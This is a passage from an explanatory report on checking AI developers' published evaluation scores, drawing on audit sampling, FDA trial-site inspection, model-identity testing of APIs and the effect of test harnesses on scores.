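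The draw also has to be random. Picking results without any system is "haphazard" rather than random selection, and IAASA's standard bars it from statistical sampling. One bias the standard mentions is avoiding items that are difficult to locate. Someone re-running AI evaluations would be similarly tempted to avoid tests with a complicated harness. If the system card's tables have five columns, taking every fifth result might select only from the column for tests without tools. Using a random number generator after the developer has fixed the list avoids both problems.

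### Giving weightier results a better chance

A plain random draw is as likely to select a trivia score as a bioweapons score. Auditors use monetary-unit sampling to give larger accounts a greater chance of selection. They draw individual dollars instead of accounts, then test whichever account contains each dollar. The method is still in use, and the summary of changes to GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) lists revisions to its example paperwork for monetary-unit samples.

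Suppose customers owe a company $1 million in total and the auditor wants 20 draws. The auditor lists the accounts in order, picks a random starting point within the first $50,000, and then selects the account containing every 50,000th dollar from there. An account of $60,000 is certain to be selected because it is larger than the $50,000 interval between draws. An account of $5,000 has a 10% chance of being selected.

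AI results have no dollar values, so the checker has to weight them by consequence. For example, 8 of the 60 results might support safety decisions and get 10 points each, 14 might be scores that buyers rely on and get 3 points each, and the other 38 might get 1 point each. The total is 160 points, so making 20 draws means taking every eighth point. The eight safety results are certain to be selected, each result that buyers rely on has a 37.5% chance, and each of the rest has a 12.5% chance.

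The checker has to weight results by how much they matter to the decision, not by their reported scores. In accounting, weighting by recorded amount is good at catching overstatement because an inflated balance is more likely to be drawn. It is poor at catching understatement, and an account recorded at zero can never be drawn. On dangerous-capability tests, a developer's motive is to report scores that are too low. If the checker weighted results by reported score, a suspicious 4% on a cyberattack test would have little chance of being drawn.

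Choosing weights takes judgement, and two reasonable checkers would choose differently, so the checker should at least fix the weights before seeing any re-run. When results have unequal chances of being selected, the simple discovery formula no longer applies, and the checker has to correct for the weights when estimating how many results are wrong overall.

### Eight for certain and twelve by lot

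In the weighted example, the eight safety results use up about ten of the 20 draws because some come up twice. It makes more sense to re-run all eight and draw the remaining 12 from the other 52. The PCAOB recommends the same division for accounts, where auditors should individually test any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and may sample the others.

The checker re-runs all eight important results, so any misstatement among them is certain to be re-run. The checker also re-runs 12 results drawn at random from the other 52. If three of those 52 are misstated, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − C(49, 12) / C(52, 12), or 55%. A purely random draw of 20 from all 60 would have a 71% chance of including at least one of three misstatements, wherever they were. The mixed design therefore has a lower chance of catching errors in the lesser results, but it guarantees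 that the important ones are re-run.

The chance of catching a misstatement among the results not chosen for certain re-running depends on how the budget is split. If four of the same 20 re-runs were chosen for certain and 16 at random, the random draws would have a 64% chance of including at least one of three such misstatements. With 12 chosen for certain and eight at random, the chance would be 43%. Raising it to 95% while keeping the eight certain re-runs would require 33 random draws, or 41 re-runs in all, about two-thirds of the list.

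If errors fell across the 60 results purely by chance, it wouldn't matter how the checker chose which to re-run, since any 20 would be equally likely to include one. The mixed design is better only if misstatements are more likely, or more harmful, among the eight. That is a reasonable assumption for safety results near a threshold, but less reasonable when the developer can guess which eight the checker will choose.

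GAO's guide gives four aims for an audit sample, taken from a 1970 article by Ijiri and Kaplan. The sample should represent the whole, include as many errors as possible so they can be corrected, cover the high-value items, and be unpredictable to managers. No single sample can maximize all four. The eight certain re-runs cover the high-value items, and the 12 random ones make the sample representative and unpredictable. A checker who wants to find more errors can use the risk signals to give suspicious results a better chance of being drawn. With the weights from the earlier example, each of the 14 results that buyers rely on would have a 45% chance of being among the 12 drawn, and each of the other 38 would have a 15% chance. In an unweighted draw, every result would have a 23% chance.

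### What the sample implies about the other results

When auditors find errors in a sample, they must project them, which means estimating the total error in the population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor adds any errors found in items that were certain to be tested rather than sampled, then compares the total with the largest error acceptable in the account.

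Errors in AI scores can't be added up like that, because three points too many on a coding test and five too few on a biology test don't make a meaningful total. The checker can instead project the number of misstated results. If one of the 12 random re-runs reveals a misstatement, the best estimate is that about four of the 52 are misstated. That estimate is very rough. By the same mathematics as the discovery formula, the checker can be 95% confident only that no more than 16 are misstated. The checker counts each misstatement among the eight once and doesn't project from them, because it didn't draw those results at random.

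The cause of an error often matters more than its projection to the full set of results. IAASA's standard requires auditors to investigate every misstatement, and if several share a feature, such as a location or type of transaction, the auditor may extend testing to everything with that feature. For AI results, the shared feature will often be a harness or a grading model. A scoring bug in one agent test is a reason to re-run every result that used the same scoring code, including those outside the sample.

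Developers will sometimes say that an error was a one-off, such as a typing mistake in one table. The IAASA standard lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly and leave it out of the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work to show that it doesn't affect the rest. That seems a good rule to copy. The developer may well be right, but a checker who accepted every such explanation without evidence would have no errors left to project.

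If all 20 re-runs agree with the reported scores, the checker can vouch for each of the eight safety results as far as a re-run can. For the other 52, the discovery formula gives an upper limit on how many are misstated. If 11 or more were misstated, a draw of 12 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time, so the checker can be 95% confident that no more than 10 are. Any misstatements must be among the 40 results that nobody re-ran. A purely random draw of 20 from the 60 would have supported a tighter limit of six misstated results in the whole list.

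"No more than 10" is a ceiling, but a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate, and the checker has found no reason to think that 10 results are wrong. It may be clearer to ask how much a clean sample should change someone's mind. Suppose the checker initially saw a 20% chance that the developer had hidden three misstatements among the 52 results, and an 80% chance that there were none. Twelve clean re-runs should lower that 20% to about 10%.

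## How the US drug regulator picks clinical trial sites to inspect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent decades choosing what to check from lists much longer than 60 results. The sponsor, the company that wants to sell a new drug, runs trials at many hospitals and clinics. At each site, a doctor called the clinical investigator recruits patients, gives them the drug or a placebo and records what happens to them. The sponsor pools these records and sends them to the FDA with its application. Because the sponsor wants approval and chose the investigators, the FDA has good reason to check their records, but it can visit only a few sites.

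*Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection* (Hein, Rantou and Schuette, 2019) used data from five applications that averaged 304 sites each. The largest covered about 15,000 patients at nearly 700 sites. If five of 304 sites had bad data and the FDA visited three at random, the discovery formula gives about a 5% chance that it would visit a bad one. The FDA instead tries to predict which sites are most worth visiting.

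### How many sites the FDA visits

*The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, estimates that the FDA inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The FDA had no complete list of trials, so the office estimated the number of sites. Sponsors had filed 15,268 applications to start testing a drug or device on people, and a sample of 107 trials from a public registry had an average of 23 sites each. Multiplying the two gives about 350,000 sites. The FDA made 2,855 site inspections over the six years. The average number of sites per trial could plausibly have been from 15 to 31, which would put the inspected share between 0.6% and 1.2%.

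That total includes trials of drugs that failed before coming up for approval, so the FDA could have inspected a larger share of the sites behind drugs it approved, but it didn't, at least for foreign sites. CenterWatch's *FDA Inspecting Few Overseas Sites* (2010) describes a later report by the same watchdog on applications approved in fiscal 2008. That year the FDA inspected 45, or 0.7%, of the foreign sites that had enrolled anyone, although more than three-quarters of the patients were at foreign sites.

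Newer figures give the number of inspections but not the number of sites, so they don't show whether the share of sites inspected has grown. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of clinical investigators, up from 437 in 2021, when the pandemic still limited travel. In the early 2000s, the FDA averaged about 480 site inspections a year.

### From a data file to a visit

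Selection starts with a file that the sponsor submits. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring Technical Conformance Guide* (2024) specifies 41 columns, with a separate row for each treatment group at each site. The columns include:

- how many patients the site screened, how many it treated and how many dropped out
- the average result on the trial's main measure
- the number of deaths and other adverse events
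- the number of protocol deviations, which are departures from the trial's written plan
- whether the investigators' disclosed financial interests reached $25,000

Because drug and placebo patients have separate rows, the FDA can work out how well the drug appeared to do at each site. Sponsors used to send this information in whatever format they liked, which slowed inspection planning. The FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024) makes the standard format mandatory from December 2026.

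The FDA's drug centre then runs the file through its site selection tool, which it began piloting in 2010. The tool also uses information that a sponsor might not have or might not volunteer. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials lists the site's inspection history, the investigator's experience, the country, and outliers and other irregularities in the data among its inputs. According to Hein and colleagues, two of whom worked at the FDA, the tool's designers interviewed experts across the agency, who named 21 features that might predict trouble and ranked them by importance. The tool turns each feature into a risk value, weights the values and adds them up. The weights therefore reflect what experienced staff believe about bad sites, which may not match how often each feature has pointed to one.

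The total ranks sites only within one application, and no fixed score triggers an inspection. Staff at the drug centre choose the sites and send the assignments to the inspectors. They try to do this early in the review, so that the sponsor has time to respond to any serious problems. A site with many patients is an obvious candidate because it has more influence on the result. Northwestern University IRB, an ethics board that prepares the university's researchers for these visits, says the sites with the most participants are typical targets of routine inspections.

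Routine inspections, which mostly verify data from finished trials, made up 75% of the total in the Inspector General's figures. The rest were for-cause inspections, which the FDA calls "directed". The FDA can order one after a complaint, after problems at an earlier inspection, or when one investigator has an unusually large number of patients. Many for-cause inspections happen while patients are still receiving treatment, so they can protect those patients as well as the data.

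### What inspectors check

Inspectors arrive with printouts of what the sponsor submitted for each patient at the site and compare them with the site's own records. In a pain trial, for example, patients might write a score in a diary every day, and the sponsor might report each patient's average. The inspector can check the daily scores against the diaries and see whether they produce the reported average. Inspectors also check whether patients gave proper consent and met the entry criteria, and whether the site can account for its supply of the drug.

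An inspection doesn't repeat the experiment, since nobody treats the patients again. The nearest equivalent for AI is re-scoring saved transcripts. By comparing the site's records with the submitted data, an inspector can find a side effect that the site never reported or a patient missing from the data. If an investigator invented the patient diaries and copied them accurately, this comparison alone wouldn't expose the fabrication, although appointment books or laboratory records might. Re-running an AI evaluation has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on the developer's records being genuine.

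### What happens after an inspection

The FDA puts each inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing significant. "Voluntary action indicated" means the inspector found problems, but none serious enough for the FDA to act on. "Official action indicated" means the FDA will take or recommend formal action. Of the 609 investigator inspections in fiscal 2024, 484 fell into the first class, 110 into the second and 15 into the third. From 2020 to 2024, 43 of 2,775 inspections, or about 1.5%, had serious findings.

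A site's class is a rough guide to whether its data were bad, because assigning it involves a lot of judgement. Between 2000 and 2005, inspectors recommended the most serious class to the drug centre 195 times, and the centre overruled them 133 times. Across the FDA's centres, the most common reasons for downgrading a case were that the violations did not merit a warning letter or that the investigator had promised to fix them. The drug centre also found violations in 26% of the cases where inspectors had recommended no action.

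Even serious findings seldom led to harsh measures. Of the 348 that the Inspector General traced, 244 ended in a warning letter. The FDA began to disqualify somebody from research in 26 cases and formally disqualified data in only two. A serious finding may concern consent forms or drug storage rather than false results, which would partly explain why harsh measures were rare.

A reviewer who doubts a site's data can also recalculate the trial's result without that site. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on placebo, and 36% of the first group improve compared with 30% of the second. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10, so the drug appears to work. One site has 5% of the patients, 50 in each group. At that site, 45 patients improved on the drug and 10 on placebo. Without it, the difference falls by more than half, to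 2.6 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to 7, so the trial no longer shows that the drug works.

The same calculation is useful before inspections because it identifies the sites that could change the conclusion, but it assumes that the problem is confined to one site. If a contractor mishandled data from all of them, dropping one would do little to correct the result, which may be one reason the FDA asks sponsors to list every outside firm they hired and what it did.

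### Whether risk scores find the bad sites

A selection tool is useful only if it finds more bad sites than a random draw would, and there is little evidence on whether such tools do. Hein and colleagues compared three approaches, including the FDA's own tool, on the five applications, without knowing which sites the FDA had inspected or what it had found.

Another was central statistical monitoring, in which software made by the Belgian company CluePoints compares each site's data with all the other sites' on many measures. Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the site were ordinary. The software combines these into one figure per site, and the researchers flagged any site whose figure was below 0.05. The method doesn't need training data from past inspections. However, a site can be unusual for innocent reasons, such as having sicker patients,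 and if every site had made the same mistake, none would stand out.

The last approach used machine learning models that FDA researchers had trained on past inspections. These models looked accurate in development. One, trained on 3,561 inspected sites, classified 89% of them correctly and identified 95% of those with serious findings. Later models only had to separate clean sites from sites with any problem. They misclassified 14% to 16% of sites, whereas calling every site clean would have misclassified about 36%.

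The FDA's tool and the statistical software mostly ranked sites differently in the five applications. The correlation between their rankings averaged only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and in at least one application, sites that ranked higher with one tended to rank lower with the other. The software's own results from detailed patient data and from site summaries had an average correlation of only 0.29, so the summaries that the FDA requires may leave out much of what the software needs.

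The best-matched pair of machine learning models, one from each year of the project, agreed on about 65% of predictions. If both had been as accurate on these sites as in development, they would have agreed on at least 75%, so at least one must have done worse on the new data.

Hein and colleagues found that no method was clearly the most accurate, and they had too few inspection results for any statistical test. Their comparison was also not entirely fair, because the FDA had used its own tool to help pick sites in three of the five applications. The study therefore can't show whether any of the methods beats chance.

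A proper test would send inspectors to some sites at random, but it could take many years. Suppose 1.5% of the sites picked by risk had serious problems, and half that share of the randomly picked sites did. The FDA would need roughly 3,100 inspections of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about ten years at the 2024 rate. Counting minor problems as well would shorten the test, but they may have little to do with whether the data are reliable.

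People who check AI evaluations might be able to run such a test sooner, because many re-runs cost far less than a site visit and misstatements may be more common than 1.5%. The random part of a mixed sample already provides a comparison group. If checkers recorded which results they picked on suspicion, which they picked at random, and what they found, they could eventually learn whether their suspicions predict misstatements.

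### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FDA's data file is probably the easiest part to copy. Developers could submit one row per reported result in a common format, and many of the FDA's columns have close counterparts in AI evaluations.

| In the FDA's file | For an AI evaluation | What an odd value might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened and treated | Runs started and runs reported | The developer kept only the runs it liked |
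| Patients who dropped out | Tasks that crashed, timed out or came off the list | Failures are missing from the score |
| Results by treatment group | Scores with and without each tool | One tool accounts for most of the result |
| Protocol deviations | Changes to the prompt or limits after testing began | Staff adjusted the test until the score suited them |
| Financial interests | Testers whose bonuses depend on the launch | The testers had a motive to shade the result |

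Recalculating a result without one item also works for AI evaluations. If a developer concludes from six tests that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, a checker can leave out each test in turn and see whether the other five still support that conclusion. If they don't, the omitted test is a good candidate for a re-run. But a trial that loses one of its 304 sites still has 303, whereas many AI safety decisions depend on a single score, and excluding it would leave no result.

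Central statistical monitoring is harder to apply to AI evaluations because it needs many sites doing the same thing, and an AI result usually comes from one team with one harness. If ten organisations ran the same model snapshot on the same 500 tasks, a checker could look for the one whose pattern of successes differed from the others. A developer's private test has no such results to compare against. Results from earlier models are a poor substitute because a new model is supposed to behave differently.

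Drug trials also separate the sponsor from the people who collect the data. The sponsor has to monitor its sites, so an investigator who cheats has to fool the sponsor as well as the FDA. An AI developer often writes the test, runs it, scores it and publishes the result itself, so an error can reach publication without anyone outside the team seeing it.

The largest difference is that the FDA has a statutory right to enter sites, sometimes without notice, and to inspect and copy paper and electronic records (*Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections*, 2025). Sponsors and investigators have to provide access, including to the computer systems that hold the data. The FDA's powers are weaker abroad, and the Inspector General found that the agency could respond to violations at a foreign site only by disregarding the data. That is still a threat to a company that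 needs the data for approval.

Someone checking AI evaluations usually has only the access the developer has agreed to give. Counting unsupported results as misstated would imitate the FDA's power to disregard data, but only if the developer accepts that rule before the draw.

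## Confirming which model is being tested

A checker who re-runs an AI evaluation sends questions to a model name, such as gpt-5 or claude-sonnet-4-6, and nothing in the text that comes back proves which model wrote it. The developer may have assigned the name to a newer version since its own test. A developer that had inflated its score could also pass the check by giving the checker a better version than the one it tested.

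### What can change behind one name

The most obvious change is to the weights, since further training produces a new model that a company can serve under the old name. A company can also keep the same weights but store them less precisely. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which engineers call quantization, saves memory and computing time and slightly changes some answers. Other changes happen in the software around the model:

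- the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's question
- safety filters, which may block a question or pass it to another model
- the reasoning effort, meaning how long the model works on a problem before it answers
- the router, which picks one of several models for each question

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It warns that its router, safety filters and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word) can still change, but it expects only minor differences in behaviour. That is probably right for most questions, but not for questions that a safety filter blocks, as happened with Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond.

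Some model names refer to a fixed snapshot and others to a version that can change, and the name doesn't always show which. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI listed GPT-5 under both a plain name and a dated one, gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's page for a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version" but lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on May 28, 2026, without renaming it.

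Google says its stable models "usually don't change", while its "latest" names switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which copies Google's changelog, gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. A developer who used this name on May 18 and a checker who used it on May 20 would have tested different models.

### How long a snapshot stays available

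Even a fixed snapshot eventually becomes unavailable. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It will shut down the released version of o3, which Epoch AI tested on FrontierMath, on December 11, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat Epoch AI's check through the standard API.

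Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. A checker can also lose access before a model is retired. In September, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a new checker may not be able to reach them even though they still run.

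Developers offer different access to models after retiring them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models, but says the company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Google's *Model versions* says that retired models are permanently deactivated. A checker who might need a snapshot next year should arrange access now.

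### How much versions and providers differ

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 by asking whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. The June version had stopped working through the problem and called almost every number composite, which was correct about half the time because half the numbers were prime. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the drop seems to have come from the missing steps. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months. A checker who mixed up the two GPT-4 snapshots would have found a 33-point gap even if the developer had reported its result accurately.

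More recent audits have compared providers that claim to serve the same model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, examined 34 such pairs in July 2026. In ten of them, the two providers' answers differed more than the answers from the most similar 5% of pairs of different models.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of closed models in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the three resellers they tested. Of 24 reseller endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model), 11 failed a fingerprint check. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence that the reseller substituted a different model, but not as proof of substitution or of intent to deceive.

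Neither audit followed endpoints over many months, so they don't show how often the model behind a supposedly fixed name changes. They do give a checker good reason to buy access from the developer rather than a reseller.

### Model equality testing

The checker wants to know whether a set of answers came from the specified model. One model gives varying answers to the same prompt, so the checker has to compare probabilities instead of single answers. The null hypothesis is that for every prompt x and every possible answer y,

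P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

where P is the specified model and Q is whatever runs behind the API. The checker rejects this hypothesis only if the answers would be very unlikely under it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical test that needs only text:

1. The checker picks a set of prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
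2. The checker collects about ten answers per prompt from the API and the same number from a trusted copy of the model, or 250 from each.
3. For every two answers to the same prompt, the checker counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the sources is the average count within the trusted set, plus the average within the API set, minus twice the average across the two sets.
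4. The checker mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new sets and calculates the distance again. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows what distances chance alone would produce.
5. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the checker rejects the null hypothesis.

For example, two answers from the trusted copy might match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the API at 14, and one answer from each at 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10), or 6. If the API ran the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

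A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference between models. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). In a harder version that compared characters, the test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of those between some neighbouring Llama models. Telling one snapshot of a model from the next is probably more like telling neighbouring Llama models apart.

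Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter threshold of 1%. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that deviated from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

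A deviation doesn't necessarily change a benchmark score. Differences in these distances explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on a coding test. The equality test can also flag trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that it flagged one company's Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

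### Tests that need fewer or shorter answers

In Zhu and colleagues' own test, the checker sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API only once and collects 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the model. The local copy scores every answer by how high its words rank among the most likely next words, and the checker notes where the API's score falls among the 100 local ones. If both sources run the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so the 100 positions, one per prompt, should spread out evenly; if they bunch together, the models differ.

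Bruckner's method relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks of this kind (including picking a number, colour or animal and flipping a coin) in four languages, for a total of $34.44. A model's pattern of one-word answers serves as a fingerprint, which the checker compares with one from a trusted source.

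| Test | What the checker needs | Queries to the API | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Text from the API and from a trusted copy | 250 | 77% median power against quantized or watermarked models |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the API; a full local copy of the model | 100 | 39% to 64% average power against 4-bit versions, 5% to 13% against 8-bit |
| Single-token fingerprint | One-word answers from the API and a trusted fingerprint | About 120, or 600 for the full set | Equal error rate of 10.6%, or 7.3% for the full set |

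The three measures of performance aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's power over every share of substituted traffic, from none to all, which makes the test look weaker than it would if the API had always used the wrong model. On the same measure, the equality test did worse than theirs against all three 4-bit versions. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions, and a result of 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate.

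An equal error rate of 7.3% means that, at one threshold, the fingerprint wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them but would also flag about 69 of the 950 that serve the right one, so most of the flags would be false. Bruckner's impostors were mostly unrelated models, and the error rate for telling apart two snapshots of the same model could be much higher.

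### No independent copy of a closed model

All of these tests compare the API with a reference the checker already trusts. The checker can download the weights of an open-weight model, but only the developer has the weights of a closed one. Zhang and colleagues could use the official APIs as their reference because they were checking resellers. When the developer's own claim is in doubt, its API isn't independent evidence, and comparing the API with itself would show only whether it had changed between two dates.

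Closed models cause practical problems too. Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, because an answer that follows reasoning may have a different pattern from an immediate one. Users of Anthropic's newest API version can no longer set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A checker can still compare answers at the default setting, but reference answers saved at another temperature would be of little use.

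### When a provider recognises the test

The tests also assume that the provider treats the checker's questions like anyone else's. A provider might recognise a checker's account or the questions of a well-known benchmark, and send only those queries to the specified model. The checker would then get accurate scores for a model that ordinary customers don't receive. A developer being checked might send the checker's questions to a stronger model than the published test used, or run them with more reasoning effort.

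Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several black-box methods, which rely only on what the API returns, against substitutions of this sort. Their results were mostly discouraging:

- Software trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell 8-bit versions from the originals. It was right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.
- Asking a model what it is usually revealed its family, but rarely its size or precision, and a system prompt telling it to claim another identity often worked.
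- When only a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the model equality test did no better than chance.
- Exact comparison failed even for honest providers. With randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts.

Log probabilities, which are based on the probability the model assigns to each word, give a stronger signal. But a checker still needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API didn't provide log probabilities.

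The substitutions these tests miss often have little effect on scores. Cai and colleagues found that one large Llama model scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A checker who only wants to confirm a score can accept that difference, though a small change to the weights could matter more for a safety result.

Testers can make it harder for a provider to detect the check by using an ordinary account. Mixing the identity questions in with the evaluation also helps, because the provider then can't easily answer the two from different models. Bruckner's questions are easy to reword, but Bruckner hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprint still works after rewording. These measures don't stop a provider from recognizing a well-known benchmark.

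### Proof that needs the developer's help

Stronger evidence requires the developer's cooperation. The simplest option is for the developer to publish a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short string computed from the weights file, when it runs an evaluation. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so the developer can't later present a different file as the one it committed to. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash. The developer should also publish hashes of the system prompt and settings, since they affect the score too.

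Attested hardware, such as the secure enclave in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, can show which model file is producing the answers, because the chip can also include a hash of the weights in the fingerprint it signs. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way on one chip, it produced text about 15% more slowly with one request, but only 3% more slowly with 64 at once. Mathematical proofs could in principle identify the model without a trusted chip, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

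| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, published at test time | The file the developer later produces is the one it committed to | Whether that file earned the score, and whether the API runs it |
| Attested hardware | Which software and weights answered during the re-run | Whether they also earned the original score; the checker must trust the chip maker |
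| Saved reference outputs | The current model answers much as the earlier one did | Small changes, and whether the saved answers came from the tested model |
| On-site access | Which file the staff loaded, and with what settings | Whether the company's records of the earlier test are accurate |

Saved outputs are the easiest of these for a developer to provide. The developer would need to save several answers to each prompt, because the equality test compares answers within each set as well as between sets. An outside body could hold the outputs so that the developer couldn't replace them later. But if the developer collected them from the wrong model, the comparison would confirm the wrong model.

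A hash and attested hardware work better together, since the hash identifies the file from the original test and the chip confirms that the same file is running now. Evaluators must still trust the developer's claim that this file produced the published score. To make that claim checkable, the developer would have to run the original evaluation on attested hardware too and keep the signed record.

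The evidence a checker should ask for depends on the result. For a coding score in a launch announcement, a fixed model name, access through the developer's own API and a few hundred saved answers are probably enough. A dangerous-capability score just below a threshold gives the developer more reason to switch models, and the snapshot it tested may never have had a public name. In that case, the checker should ask for a hash of the weights and either attested hardware or permission to watch staff load the weights.

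## Rebuilding the test setup: prompts, tools, budgets and scoring

A checker who tests the right model snapshot can still get a different score if they present the questions differently. To repeat an evaluation faithfully, they need the developer's harness as well as its model, and a harness contains many small choices that may not appear in the system card.

### One question on its way to a score

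Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, uses the same questions and answers. But the program that runs the test also sets the temperature, puts each question into a template with instructions for the model, and may add a system message. Epoch AI compared four public programs and found that no two ran the test the same way.

| Program | Instructions added to the question | System message | Default temperature |
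|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step; end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Two of the four programs come from OpenAI, so knowing that OpenAI ran the test wouldn't tell a checker which template it used.

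Telling a model to think step by step used to matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-4 on the prime-number test, but newer models usually reason before they answer without being told to. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely next word.

The program then sends the text through the developer's interface, which limits the length of the reply. A model that reasons for too long may hit the limit before it gives a letter. Next, the program searches the reply for the answer. A strict program that looks for "Answer: C" will mark a right answer wrong if the model ends with "the correct option is (C)". Five such replies would lower the model's score by 2.5 points. GPQA Diamond needs no grading model, unlike SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

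Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant on 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Developers' reported scores on this test also match those from independent runs. A checker probably doesn't need to worry much about exact prompt wording on this test, although 198 questions are too few to rule out a real effect of two or three points.

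### Faults at the hosting company

Many companies host open-weight models, and a company can serve the right model badly. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut replies short, sometimes because the real length limit was lower than advertised. Amazon Bedrock, which Epoch AI reached through the reseller OpenRouter, never received the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed equally well at "low" and "high".

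In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. Under that rule, a model that would otherwise score 80% drops to 76% if the host loses 5% of its replies at random. Faults like these mostly lower scores, so they could make a developer's honestly reported coding score look inflated or a dangerous model look safe. They are easy to spot if the checker counts the failed, empty and cut-off replies and reports the number next to the score.

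Hosts had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which suggests that checks in launch week are the most likely to be affected by hosting problems. The developer's own service is the obvious reference, but Epoch AI warns that it often has weaker data-security guarantees than other hosts, which is a problem if the questions are private.

### Why agent tests depend more on the harness

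In an agent test, the harness determines what the model can see and do at every step. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI. On tau-bench, where the model deals with simulated customers, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference just from using its own interface instead of the standard one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

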